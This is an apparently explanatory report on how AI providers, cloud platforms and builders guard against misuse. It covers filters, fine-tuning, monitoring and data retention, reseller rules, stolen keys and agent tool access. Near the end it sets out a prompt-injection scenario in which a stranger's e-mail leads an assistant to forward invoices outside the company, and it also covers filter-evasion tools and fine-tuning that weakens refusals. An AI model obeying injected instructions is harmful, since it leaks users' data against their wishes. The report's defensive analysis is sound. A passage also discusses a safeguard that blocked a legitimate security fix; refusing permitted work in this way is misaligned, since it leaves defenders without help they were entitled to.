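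Customers can change the defaults, however. Microsoft describes all its safety policies for OpenAI's models as configurable. According to its instructions, any customer may adjust how severe content must be before a filter reacts, so a builder can loosen a filter considerably without approval. Turning a filter partly or fully off does require approval. Only "managed customers" may apply for full control, and Microsoft was not accepting new managed customers when it wrote the instructions.

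OpenAI documents its biology and cybersecurity checks for its own products and API, so a builder using Azure should not assume that those checks run there alongside Microsoft's filters. A customer using OpenAI's API directly should likewise not assume that a general filter is on.

Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* says that the automatic retry after a classifier block works on Anthropic's own API and on Claude Platform on AWS (Amazon's cloud). Builders who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Foundry have to run extra software for the retry, according to AI API Radar, an unofficial tracker. A missing retry makes a product less convenient but doesn't let harmful requests through.

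The same tracker lists two conditions that matter more for safety. Bedrock customers must opt in to sharing data with the provider before they can use Fable 5, and Vertex AI customers must sign a safety addendum. If this is right, buying through a platform can add obligations. The platform also affects who has the records. Anthropic advises Bedrock customers to turn on their own storage of prompts and answers if they want to examine them later.

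Anthropic's rules apply across these routes. ConductAtlas, a site that summarises company policies, reports that the version effective from 12 November 2026 covers customers of cloud platforms and the end users of other companies' products. Anthropic's rules can therefore bind a user of the writing assistant even if its name never appears on the screen, but the builder decides whether any general filter checks what that user types.

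### A filter that worked only in the test window

Even a filter that the builder has switched on may not work in the finished product. In December 2025 a Foundry customer reported on Microsoft's public help forum that a filter they had created and attached to a model worked in the window where builders try out a model. It did not work when an agent, a program that uses the model to carry out tasks, called the same model. Varshney (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's external staff, replied that the older version of Foundry might not apply such filters consistently to agents.

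This is one customer's report with a tentative diagnosis, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is. It shows how a builder can test its safeguards and still be wrong about them. Builders therefore need to test the finished product over the same connection their users' requests will use.

### How well do the platforms' filters work?

Palo Alto Networks' *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market* compared the filters of three large, unnamed cloud platforms. The company sells AI security products, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses. It completed the tests before 10 March 2025, and the platforms may have changed their filters since.

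The testers used the same language model on all three platforms, turned on every relevant filter and chose the strictest settings. They sent 1,000 harmless prompts, including maths questions, requests for code review and factual questions. They also sent 123 harmful prompts from a public collection of attacks, chosen because human graders had judged them successful against a model.

| Platform's input filter | Harmful prompts missed (of 123) | Harmless prompts blocked (of 1,000) |
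|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 58 (47%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Platform 2 | 11 (9%) | 6 (0.6%) |
| Platform 3 | 9 (7%) | 131 (13.1%) |

Platforms 2 and 3 missed almost the same number of harmful prompts, but Platform 3 blocked more than twenty times as many harmless ones. This difference would matter a lot in live use, where most requests are harmless. If ten requests in 10,000 were harmful, each filter would miss about one of the ten at the measured rates, but Platform 2 would block about 60 harmless requests and Platform 3 about 1,300. The resulting complaints would give a builder using Platform 3 a strong reason to loosen the filter.

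How much this matters depends on the product. Of Platform 3's 131 mistakes, 95 involved maths questions. Those mistakes would ruin a tutoring site but hardly affect the writing assistant. Requests for code review caused mistakes on all three platforms.

With the input filters off, the output filters stopped two, one and none of the 123 attempts. The model often refused by itself, which left the output filters nothing to block, so these figures don't measure how good those filters are. They suggest that a builder who sees few harmful answers may be relying mainly on the model's training, and would learn how good the filter is only when that training failed.

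The miss rates don't carry over to ordinary misuse either. The harmful prompts had all succeeded before, which makes them harder to catch than a typical harmful request, but they also came from a public collection that the platforms could have used to improve their filters, and a determined attacker would try new ones. Few builders will choose the strictest setting for everything, so their filters may miss more. The 2026 experiments by Yang and by Alotaibi and Ahmed are newer and don't come from a company selling filters to these platforms' customers, but they tested other safeguards, so they don't show how the platforms' filters perform now.

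### Fine-tuning can weaken the refusals

The model's training to refuse is the only layer that every product inherits, and some customers can alter it through fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on their own examples. The customer uploads the examples, and the provider trains an adjusted copy of the model and runs it on its own servers. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* gives a minimum of ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100.

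Fine-tuning a model on new examples changes its weights, and its trained refusals are not stored in a separate, protected part of them. If the examples all show the model doing what the user asks, it may become more willing to comply in general, even when every example is harmless. A customer can cause this deliberately, or by accident while teaching the model to write in a certain style.

Microsoft checks for this at two points. It screens the training examples and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. It then tests the finished model before the customer can use it. The screening catches openly harmful examples but misses harmless ones that happen to weaken refusals. The tests can detect weakened refusals, but only on the subjects their questions cover.

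OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm instructions and advice on illegal acts, and blocks the model if too many answers in a category fail. A model can still pass with some failures, and OpenAI advises customers to run their own tests too. A builder that tested its product before fine-tuning the model has to test it again afterwards.

OpenAI is now closing this service. It stopped accepting new organisations in May 2026, and active customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Models that customers have already adjusted will keep running until OpenAI retires the versions they are based on. The models that the service accepts belong to the GPT-4.1 family of April 2025, which is less capable than current models and predates the risk checks that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. A product still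 running on an adjusted copy may therefore have weaker refusals without those newer checks to compensate.

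## How is misuse detected when it arrives through another company's product?

The checks a product inherits mostly examine one request at a time, but a harmful project can consist of requests that each look harmless. Detecting such a project requires connecting requests that come from the same person or serve the same purpose, which neither the provider nor the builder can always do alone.

### Requests that look harmless one at a time

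Someone who wants to defraud bank customers can get what they need without asking for a fake bank message. They can ask on Monday for a polite notice about account security, on Tuesday for a web form with a password field, and on Wednesday for a program that sends a text to a list of numbers. Honest businesses ask for all of these things. The requests deserve a closer look when one person makes all three in a week, but that person might still have a legitimate reason, such as working for a bank.

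Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions other misuse that is visible only across many requests, including spying and extortion campaigns and people submitting hundreds of variations of a prompt to get one through. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that requests made with stolen access keys also look ordinary individually, so the provider has to notice that the customer's traffic has changed.

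In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the best-known campaign found by monitoring. It had noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its coding tool, in mid-September. It investigated for about ten days, closing accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It estimated that the model had done 80% to 90% of the work.

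The monitoring detected the campaign only after the group had broken into a small number of its targets and the model had carried out many tasks that individually looked like routine technical work. Anthropic revealed little about which signal first stood out, so outsiders can't judge whether the monitoring would catch the next campaign. The group was using Anthropic's own tool, which gave Anthropic the accounts and the history behind each request. If the same tasks had come through several builders' products, Anthropic would have had much less information.

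A later operation targeted about 50 organisations. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), which cites Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Dividing the work this way leaves only a fragment of the attack in each session.

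### Telling one end user from thousands

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the writing assistant for small businesses has 5,000 users who each send 20 requests a day, all under the builder's single access key. The provider's classifier wrongly flags one innocent request in 1,000, or about 100 a day. If one user starts preparing a fraud and the classifier flags ten of that person's requests, the daily total rises to about 110. Chance alone moves the daily total by about ten in either direction, so the provider has no reason to look further.

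If the builder sends a code for each user, such as OpenAI's safety identifier, the provider can count flags per person. An innocent user gets one flag every 50 days on average, so ten in a day stand out. If false flags were random, even three in a day from one innocent user would occur only about twice a year in the whole product. But false flags cluster on some users, such as someone who trains bank staff to spot fraud, so the provider needs a way to ask the builder about a person before blocking them.

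The builder can make the identifier by putting a user's account number through a one-way function, which always turns the same number into the same code. Mixing in a secret key prevents anyone else from finding the account number by running guesses through the function, so only the builder can connect the code to an account.

This protects privacy but limits detection. If every builder uses its own secret key, one person has a different code in each product, and the provider can't tell that a notice written in one product and a web form made in another were for the same user. Someone who spreads the ten flagged requests over ten accounts also gets ten codes, each of which looks like one of the roughly 100 users who get a false flag that day. A dishonest builder can also send whatever codes it likes.

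Counting flags also fails when the classifier flags none of the requests. If the three requests in the fraud example all passed, the only way to recognise the project would be to analyse their text together, which requires someone to have kept it.

### What the builder's own records add

The builder is often in the best position to detect misuse. Educative, a site for programming courses, notes in a lesson on content safety that the application can track a user's identity, past sessions and request frequency, which a filter on single requests can't. The builder also knows what its users normally do. A sudden series of requests for computer code would look odd to the builder of the writing assistant, but not to a provider that serves thousands of coding tools.

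A builder that wants to review past conversations generally has to store them itself. Anthropic offers customers a Compliance API that sends records of their activity to their security software, but these records don't include prompts and answers from the Claude Platform, where builders buy access to its models. A builder that deletes its logs to save money or protect privacy can't recover the conversations through the API.

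If a cloud platform suspects abuse, it can usually contact only the builder that holds the account. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may email a customer to ask how it uses the service, and may suspend its access if it doesn't reply. The email goes to the address registered for the account, so a builder can lose access because nobody reads that mailbox. A builder that does reply still has to work out which of its users caused the problem, and may be unable to without logs or identifiers.

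### What zero data retention removes

Under zero data retention, the provider could still count flags without keeping any text. But it can't search past messages for patterns or reread old traffic when it learns of a new kind of attack.

In June 2026 Anthropic decided that zero retention was too risky for its most capable models and began requiring 30 days of retention for them on every platform. The November version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six: Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and the restricted Mythos models with the same numbers. Eligible customers can still use other Claude models with zero retention. Limiting the requirement to the strongest models makes sense for attacks that only they can carry out, but it does less against ordinary fraud, because an older model can also write a convincing bank message.

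The company that runs the platform holds the records. Anthropic keeps them for customers who use its own service, while records of Amazon Bedrock traffic stay with AWS and records of traffic through Google's cloud stay with Google. AWS does not share the stored text with the companies that made the models. If attackers use Claude partly through Bedrock and partly through Anthropic, each company has only part of the evidence, and the two can connect it only by sharing their findings.

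The amount of traffic AWS stores also depends on the model. For Fable 5 and 5.1, the European edition of its documentation describes storing all traffic for up to 30 days. For most OpenAI models, AWS stores only what a classifier has flagged. Storing only flagged traffic protects privacy better, and it may be enough to investigate repeated attempts at something openly harmful. But it can't reveal a harmful project made up of requests that the classifier didn't flag, because AWS doesn't store them.

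### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Many regulated companies could not accept Anthropic storing records for 30 days. After consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* on 1 September 2026, and opened it as a public beta on 23 November. EFS stores the records in the customer's own cloud account instead.

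The model's answer and the immediate checks work as before. An encrypted record then goes into storage that the customer rents from Amazon or Google. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation, this record may contain the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning. The customer holds the encryption keys, sets the access rules and keeps the audit log. Abdullahi adds in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that Anthropic promptly deletes its temporary copies.

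Automated software searches the stored records for patterns. Anthropic's examples are attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the records go back 30 days and that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software on them in occasional 15-minute scans. Help Net Security reports that for customers on Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company operates the whole system and the data stays in its environment. Neither the cloud company's staff nor Anthropic's can read the conversations.

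When the software finds suspicious conversations, it creates a Safety Case, an alert that lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the conversations' reference numbers, but none of their text. The customer can feed this alert into the software its security team already uses. Metz reports that Anthropic also gets an alert, but no access to the data behind it.

The customer's security team then investigates, decides what to do and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi. This may be difficult because the customer's staff can't directly read the protected safety records in their own storage, according to Exame. A company that wants to see exactly what a suspicious user typed may therefore still need its own logs.

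A large bank can manage this. Banks already monitor their employees for misconduct, and their security teams have clearance to read confidential material. The company behind the writing assistant might have four employees and nobody to answer an alert on a Saturday. The standard arrangement would protect it better. Under that arrangement, Anthropic keeps the data, and its own approved reviewers can look at conversations that the software flags.

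The division of labour also assumes that the customer is honest. If the customer is misusing the model, the full alert goes to that customer, and Anthropic has to decide what to do using only a category and some reference numbers. Anthropic reduces this risk by admitting only eligible organisations.

### What the system does not cover

On Anthropic's own platform, EFS applies only to requests sent through the main programming interface, in an environment the customer has set up for it. According to Exame, it does not automatically cover uploaded files, stored batch results, or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for agents. Agent sessions are the most important of these, because a long attack is likely to use them. Microsoft's Foundry did not support EFS when the beta opened.

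This system is not well suited to third-party products, because the customer is the company that buys access and Anthropic does not know who that company's end users are. In September, Anthropic was still working on support for products that serve other eligible businesses. Even with that support, a Safety Case would identify a conversation, and the product's builder would have to match it to a person.

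Monitoring can also miss attackers who spread their work out over time. Help Net Security noted in September that Anthropic had not specified how long a period its software analyses together. If records are kept for 30 days, steps taken two months apart will never be in storage together. Anthropic has argued that detection needs storage for "a meaningful period of time", but not that 30 days is the right length.

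Separate storage also makes it harder for Anthropic to correlate activity across accounts, which it wants to do because sophisticated attackers use several. If three customers each keep their records in their own cloud accounts, Anthropic may be able to compare only the alerts it receives, and three alerts in the same category are weak evidence of a single attacker. More detailed alerts would make a link easier to find, but would also reveal more about each customer's work.

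Some customers have neither arrangement. Until EFS is ready for them, Anthropic lets eligible organisations use the Fable models with zero retention for their internal applications, and certain products built on Claude may offer this option to their own business customers. AWS says the exception ends on 31 December 2026 for its customers. Anthropic introduced retention because it considered checks on single requests insufficient for these models. For selected customers, however, it is now relying on those checks for several months. It can withdraw the exception if it sees misuse.

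The banks and software companies quoted in the announcement mostly praise their control over the data. Their comments don't show how many attacks the monitoring catches or how many false alarms it raises.

### What OpenAI and the cloud companies do

OpenAI is developing a similar system, Private Safety Processing, and was testing it with early customers in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, but not the text of those interactions. Customers can keep the data on infrastructure they control or leave it with OpenAI, encrypted under their own keys.

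| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who learns of a suspicious pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard retention | Anthropic, for 30 days | Anthropic |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, for 30 days | The customer in detail, Anthropic without the text |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | OpenAI, without the text |
| Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock | AWS, for up to 30 days | AWS |
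| Most OpenAI models on Bedrock | AWS, flagged traffic only | AWS |

OpenAI's signal goes to OpenAI, which matters when the builder is dishonest, but an honest builder would get more use from an alert it can investigate itself. A provider could use both, and the alert Metz describes brings Anthropic's system close to that.

Like AWS, Google stores the retained Claude traffic in its own cloud. Anthropic says that Microsoft Foundry customers who have zero retention must open a separate Azure subscription, with retention on, to use Anthropic's most capable models. Their other work can stay under zero retention, where nobody compares its text over time.

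### The privacy objection

Monitoring of this kind stores everyone's conversations to find a few abusers. Even if nobody reads them, a law firm or drug company that lets Anthropic hold its data may have to notify its own clients, change contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage. Other rules limit who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Metz reports that Anthropic wrote in a report that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to ...".

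Anthropic first responded by restricting access, so under standard retention its staff can't read conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers may open one for reasons such as an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its software has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a log that shows eligible customers when a person has viewed their data. The log doesn't cover automated processing, so customers can't use it to find out what the software examined.

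These measures still require customers to trust Anthropic with the data. EFS addresses that problem for the company that buys access, but the person typing into a builder's product has no say in the arrangement. Because the customer holds the storage, the builder or that person's employer now keeps a month of their conversations. Encryption that the storing company's own staff can't easily undo would limit the harm, but a builder can always keep its own readable log, and may need one to investigate an alert.

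OpenAI is also testing a stricter approach, which Metz calls private inference, that hides customers' prompts and the model's answers from OpenAI even during processing. Any misuse check would then have to run inside the same sealed environment, and OpenAI would have to rely on its results without seeing the conversation.

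## Who may obtain or resell access to a model, and can the rules be enforced?

Monitoring may identify someone who misuses a model, but closing their account achieves little if a reseller will quickly supply another, so control over access is also a layer of defence. It keeps some people out and gives the provider a customer to act against when another layer detects misuse. But it checks the account holder, who is rarely the person typing the request when access passes through a long chain of intermediaries.

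### OpenAI's approval rule

OpenAI's requirement of prior approval, which applies from 20 November 2026, is aimed mainly at model routers, which pass each request to one of many companies' models, and AI gateways, which give a customer's software a single connection to several companies' models. An approved service must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and align its enforcement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). Huxiu's Chinese commentary *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026) interprets aligned enforcement as a shared ban, so that a user blocked by one approved service could not simply move to another. The two services would then need to recognise the same person, and a pseudonymous code that only one of them can trace would not be enough.

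The writing assistant for small businesses needs no approval because it uses the model for its own features, but a website that offers a blank text box and a menu of models does need approval. OpenAI's policy does not define direct access, and many products fall between these two cases, such as a coding tool that lets its users choose the model. According to OpenAI's *We’re updating our Usage Policies*, existing contracts continue to apply, along with any permissions they expressly grant. Two services that look identical to their users may therefore have different obligations.

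The rule lets OpenAI act against an unapproved reseller without first showing that one of the reseller's customers did something harmful. This is a considerable advantage because OpenAI may be unable to tell which customer sent which request.

### Anthropic's rules on resale and regions

Anthropic forbids reselling or relaying access to Claude "through unauthorized means". Its policy of 12 November 2026 gives as examples services that route requests through consumer subscriptions and services that misrepresent the product or client (the software that connects to Claude) being used. For instance, a reseller might make its customers' traffic look like one subscriber using Anthropic's own app. The policy still allows authorised resellers and cloud platforms to sell access.

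Other clauses prohibit customers from opening a new account to escape a ban, giving a banned person access, coordinating harmful activity across several accounts, or using stolen payment details.

Anthropic also restricts access by region. Its rule excludes organisations headquartered or registered in an unsupported region, and those controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). A subsidiary in a supported country therefore doesn't qualify if its parent company doesn't. The ban also covers providing access to end users, so a builder has to know where its users are and who owns its business customers. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification of its existing policy.

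The policy also binds the end users of other companies' products, but Anthropic can't close their accounts because they don't have accounts with Anthropic. If a user of the writing assistant breaks the rules, Anthropic can ask the builder to remove that user, or it can restrict the builder's account.

### Penalties and enforcement

The penalties in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies are mostly commercial. OpenAI may withdraw access or impose other penalties, and customers can appeal. Anthropic may warn a customer or slow, limit, suspend or end their service.

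Anthropic can also now act when it suspects a violation, whereas under the September 2025 version of its policy it had to learn of one (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*). This helps against resellers, who hide the evidence that would prove a violation, but it also makes it easier for an honest builder to lose service by mistake. The new policy partly offsets this risk by including warnings and limits among the possible responses. Under the new policy, a request blocked by an automatic safeguard also does not by itself indicate a violation.

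How much a penalty hurts depends on what the customer has to lose. In August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX, the new owner of the coding tool Cursor, that it planned to end the tool's access to its models on 12 November. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. OpenAI then extended the deadline, and in early December the companies announced a new agreement with stronger protections on how the tool, now called Grok Build, may use the models and their outputs. The news report *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) describes these events but not the protections, and neither company disclosed the financial terms, so outsiders can't judge how much OpenAI gained. The threat mattered because Grok Build had a product and customers to protect, whereas an anonymous seller with many accounts can lose one and keep operating.

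Neither usage policy reports how many resellers the company has closed. OpenAI did publish figures for one campaign in July 2026, whose operators wanted material for training another model. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI recorded 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 accounts on 24 and 25 July. That is at most about four requests per account on average, far too few for most accounts to stand out individually. OpenAI later linked the campaign to more than 15,000 users and stopped the activity by 28 July. It suspended or restricted accounts and strengthened its sign-up checks. The figures show that OpenAI can connect thousands of accounts when they behave alike, but they include only the accounts OpenAI found.

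### The unofficial resale market

Much resold access costs far less than the official price. Huxiu describes "account pools", in which a reseller gathers accounts and uses their allowances to serve its customers' requests. Some accounts are stolen or leaked, and others come from discounted subscriptions, free credit or mass registration. Access from these pools sells for 5% to 30% of the official price. Sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, advertise unlimited monthly use for 44.9 yuan.

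The larger services are more visible. Justin Sun, founder of the Tron blockchain, launched one, b.ai, in May 2026, and it had more than two million users by early July. It lets people log in with a blockchain identity and pay anonymously. Approved intermediaries have to investigate misuse, so Huxiu concludes that b.ai must either change substantially or give up OpenAI's models. OpenRouter, which offers more than 300 models and charges a 5.5% fee when customers add money, seems much more likely to win approval.

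Huxiu also speculates that OpenAI chose approval over a ban for two reasons. Customers who lost their reseller would probably switch to another company's model instead of buying from OpenAI, and an approved reseller takes over some of the work of supervising them. The second reason has a safety drawback, because the reseller would be policing the customers who pay it.

Buyers in the unofficial market can't be sure which safeguards they get, or even which model. *Real Money, Fake Models*, an audit that Huxiu cites, compared unofficial services with the official ones. The unofficial services performed up to 47% worse, and their safety behaviour was unpredictable. Tests that compared a "fingerprint" of each service's answers with that of the real model failed to confirm the model's identity in 45.83% of cases. A builder who buys from such a reseller therefore can't count even on the model's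 trained refusals.

Some resellers attack their customers. *Your Agent Is Mine* tested 28 paid services and 400 free ones. Nine injected malicious code, 17 tried to take Amazon cloud credentials planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency. A builder who uses a cheap reseller may therefore expose their access keys, which a thief can use or sell.

### Stolen keys and the Storm-2139 lawsuit

A stolen API key is valuable because the provider has already approved its owner. Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 shows how people the provider never approved can end up using such keys.

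The group used Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which hosted OpenAI's models for business customers. In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using paying customers' access keys to produce images that broke its rules, according to a complaint it filed in a federal court in Virginia that December. Those customers included companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft did not know exactly how the group had obtained all the keys. Steven Masada of Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* (2025) that the group's software had exploited customer credentials exposed on public websites.

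Masada described the resale chain in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). "Creators" wrote the tools, "providers" adapted and supplied them to customers, often at several levels of service and price, and "users" made images, many of them sexual images of celebrities. The tools let people use the stolen access without programming skills, and Microsoft alleged that the tools also helped users get around its content controls.

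Microsoft first sued ten unnamed people, alleging computer fraud and racketeering, among other claims. A court order allowed it to seize a website the operation relied on. When the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members of the group began to blame one another, some in e-mails to Microsoft's lawyers. In February Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations, and it was preparing referrals to law enforcement. This account comes entirely from Microsoft, which was a party to the case.

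The account check failed completely because every request carried a valid key from a real company. Stricter identity checks on new customers would not have helped. The filters kept running, but at least some of the images got past them. Detection worked, but only after the misuse had begun. Microsoft could then revoke the group's access and add countermeasures, which worked because the model ran on Microsoft's own servers.

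The lawsuit could reach people who had never been Microsoft's customers, which closing accounts could not do. But it was filed about five months after the discovery, and a US court order has limited force against a developer in Iran. The owners of the keys could have acted earlier and more cheaply by keeping them off public websites, replacing them regularly and setting an alert for unusual spending.

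### Ordinary, verified and approved access

Providers also vary the safeguards according to how much they know about a customer. The more sensitive the function, the more they ask.

| Access | What it allows | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Models with the standard safeguards | Registration |
| Verified organisation (OpenAI, on its terms of April 2025) | More advanced capabilities through the API | Government identity document |
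| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | General models for defensive security work | Application and separate approval |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Models trained for security work, for authorised attack tests | Application and separate approval |
| Cyber and life sciences verification programmes (Anthropic) | Claude with adjusted safeguards in that subject | Application, with criteria set by each programme |

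OpenAI introduced its organisation check in April 2025. The check required a document from a supported country, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* (2025). This makes it much harder to open many accounts. In the earlier invented example, an attacker needed 200 accounts to get 1,000 tries. If each account had to be a verified organisation, an attacker with one document would need about 49 years to open them all. Getting other people's documents would shorten that time, but each one costs money and adds a risk of discovery.

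Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that verifying organisations would give "a false sense of security" if providers relied on it alone. The check did not verify individual users, and a criminal could hijack an account that had already passed it. She wanted providers to monitor each account for abnormal behaviour as well. The Storm-2139 case supports both points.

The approved tiers for cybersecurity exist because defenders and attackers often need the same help. Someone who wants to repair a weakness in a bank's website must first find it and may have to show that it is real. With approval, the provider knows who is asking and can relax its refusals for people it has checked. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists analysing malware and testing repairs among the uses of Daybreak Blue. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into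 its own systems, and reproducing known weaknesses.

An approved account is also a better target for thieves, because its safeguards are weaker. From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required members of an earlier programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to use a login that resists phishing, according to a digest of its announcements by ice-ice-bear (2026). Organisations could instead confirm that their own login system resisted phishing. Such a login guards against someone tricking an employee out of a password, but it would not protect an access key that the employee has posted online by mistake.

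If a company could pass its approved access on to others, they could use the model without being checked. OpenAI grants particular partners exceptions in areas such as national security, and it limits each exception to the approved partner, use and conditions. A security company with such an exception can't extend it to its own customers unless the approval covers them.

For a short time in 2026, the US government also decided who could use some models. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners because of the model's cybersecurity abilities. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, CNN, 2026) cites a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described approval "customer by customer". The Commerce Department had already barred foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which led Anthropic to withdraw them.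 The restrictions on GPT-5.6 ended within about two weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### Do the checks hurt defenders more than criminals?

OpenAI objected to the government's approval process partly because it kept the best tools from "cyber defenders". Some defenders make the same complaint about the companies' own checks.

*Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, November 2026) is a software engineer's account of asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product he was responsible for. Claude Code found a flaw that one line of code would fix, but a safeguard then stopped the work. To apply to Anthropic's cyber verification programme, he would have had to wait several business days for a reply, hand over an identity document and give up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. He instead used open-weight models such as GLM 5.3, which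 confirmed the flaw and helped him fix it. He argues that criminals don't apply for permission, because they can use models with the safeguards removed.

He is right that the check would not have stopped a criminal from finding that flaw, because an open-weight model could find it too. In this case the safeguard delayed a defender and protected nobody. Losing the retention exemption is easier to justify. If the provider relaxes its classifiers for a customer, its records of what the customer does matter more, since little else would reveal that an approved account had changed hands.

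The usual reply is that a check can be useful without stopping every criminal, because it can make misuse harder and delay it. If only a closed model can find a certain kind of flaw, keeping criminals away from it gives defenders some months to find and repair such flaws before open-weight models catch up. If that lead is nine months, a defender who waits a week for approval loses about a fortieth of it, which seems reasonable. But if criminals are already exploiting a flaw, the break-in could happen during that week.

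So the reply is strongest for work that only the newest models can do, and for defenders who apply before they need access. A hospital's security team can get approval in advance, but an engineer working alone probably won't have approval when he discovers a problem, and is less likely to have anyone to handle the application. Providers could reduce the harm by allowing routine repairs without approval and keeping the checks for tasks that open-weight models can't yet do. They would have to revise which tasks need approval every few months as the open models improved.

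One engineer's experience doesn't show how often the checks obstruct legitimate work. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many people apply, how long they wait and how many the providers turn away, and Anthropic's policy gives none of these figures.

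## What safeguards are needed when an application can act through connected tools?

An application that can send e-mail, move files, make payments or run code needs limits on its actions, as well as checks on its users and filters on its text. Someone with no account anywhere in the chain can misuse it by sending it a message, and the harm can come from an ordinary action that no text filter would recognise as harmful. The application builder and its customer have to set most of these limits, because they control the connections.

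### How an e-mail can give an assistant instructions

A model needs the builder's software to send an e-mail. The software lists the available tools in the model's input, and the model generates a request to use one, for example to send a particular text to a particular address. The software carries out the request with a credential that the customer has granted, often a long code called a token. It then adds the result to the model's input, and the model generates its next request.

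Suppose the builder of the writing assistant for small businesses connects it to a customer's mailbox so that it can summarise incoming mail, draft replies and forward invoices to the bookkeeper. A stranger e-mails the company and includes an instruction for the assistant to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. When an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the model receives the stranger's instruction along with the employee's request. If it follows both, it sends the invoices to the outside address.

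In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions into content that a model will process for somebody else. This is possible because the model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates them.

Filters have little to detect here because the employee's request is innocent, the stranger's sentence could pass for a note to a colleague, and the invoices are ordinary documents. Forwarding them is wrong only because nobody at the company wanted it. The provider's account checks don't help either, since the stranger never signs in.

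Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant had a flaw of this kind, known as EchoLeak. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls it "zero-click", meaning that a specially written e-mail could expose sensitive data without the user doing anything. The flaw has since been fixed, but any assistant that processes strangers' mail faces the same general problem.

### Who controls each layer

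| Layer in the mailbox example | Who controls it | What the model provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum permissions | The customer's administrator, within what the mail service offers and the builder requests | Nothing |
| Separating instructions from outside content | The builder, which labels each piece of text | Train the model to respect the labels |
| Limits on where data may go | The customer and the builder | Nothing |
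| Human approval | The builder creates the step, the customer's staff decide | Train the model to ask first |
| Action log | The builder and the mail service | Record the requests the model generated |
| Revoking access | The customer or the mail service | Cut the builder off from the model |

The model provider sees at most the text that goes into the model and the requests that come out. It doesn't hold the access token for a connected mailbox, and it can't tell whether an unfamiliar address belongs to a thief or to the company's new accountant. Even if it suspects an attack, it can only withhold the model's answer or cut off the developer's access.

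A provider that builds the product itself can add safeguards around the model. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an automated attacker that made up to 100 attempts in each test environment, adapting as it went. With Claude Opus 4.5 and no other safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded. Adding the older safeguards lowered this only to 7.6%, while the improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. Another company's browser agent doesn't automatically get these safeguards, even if it uses the same model.

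### Permissions and the contents of the mailbox

*Privacy and Security Challenges in AI Agents*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an agent that gets access to all of a person's e-mail in order to file the receipts from one conference trip. A successful prompt injection could then reach everything the agent can reach, however narrow the task.

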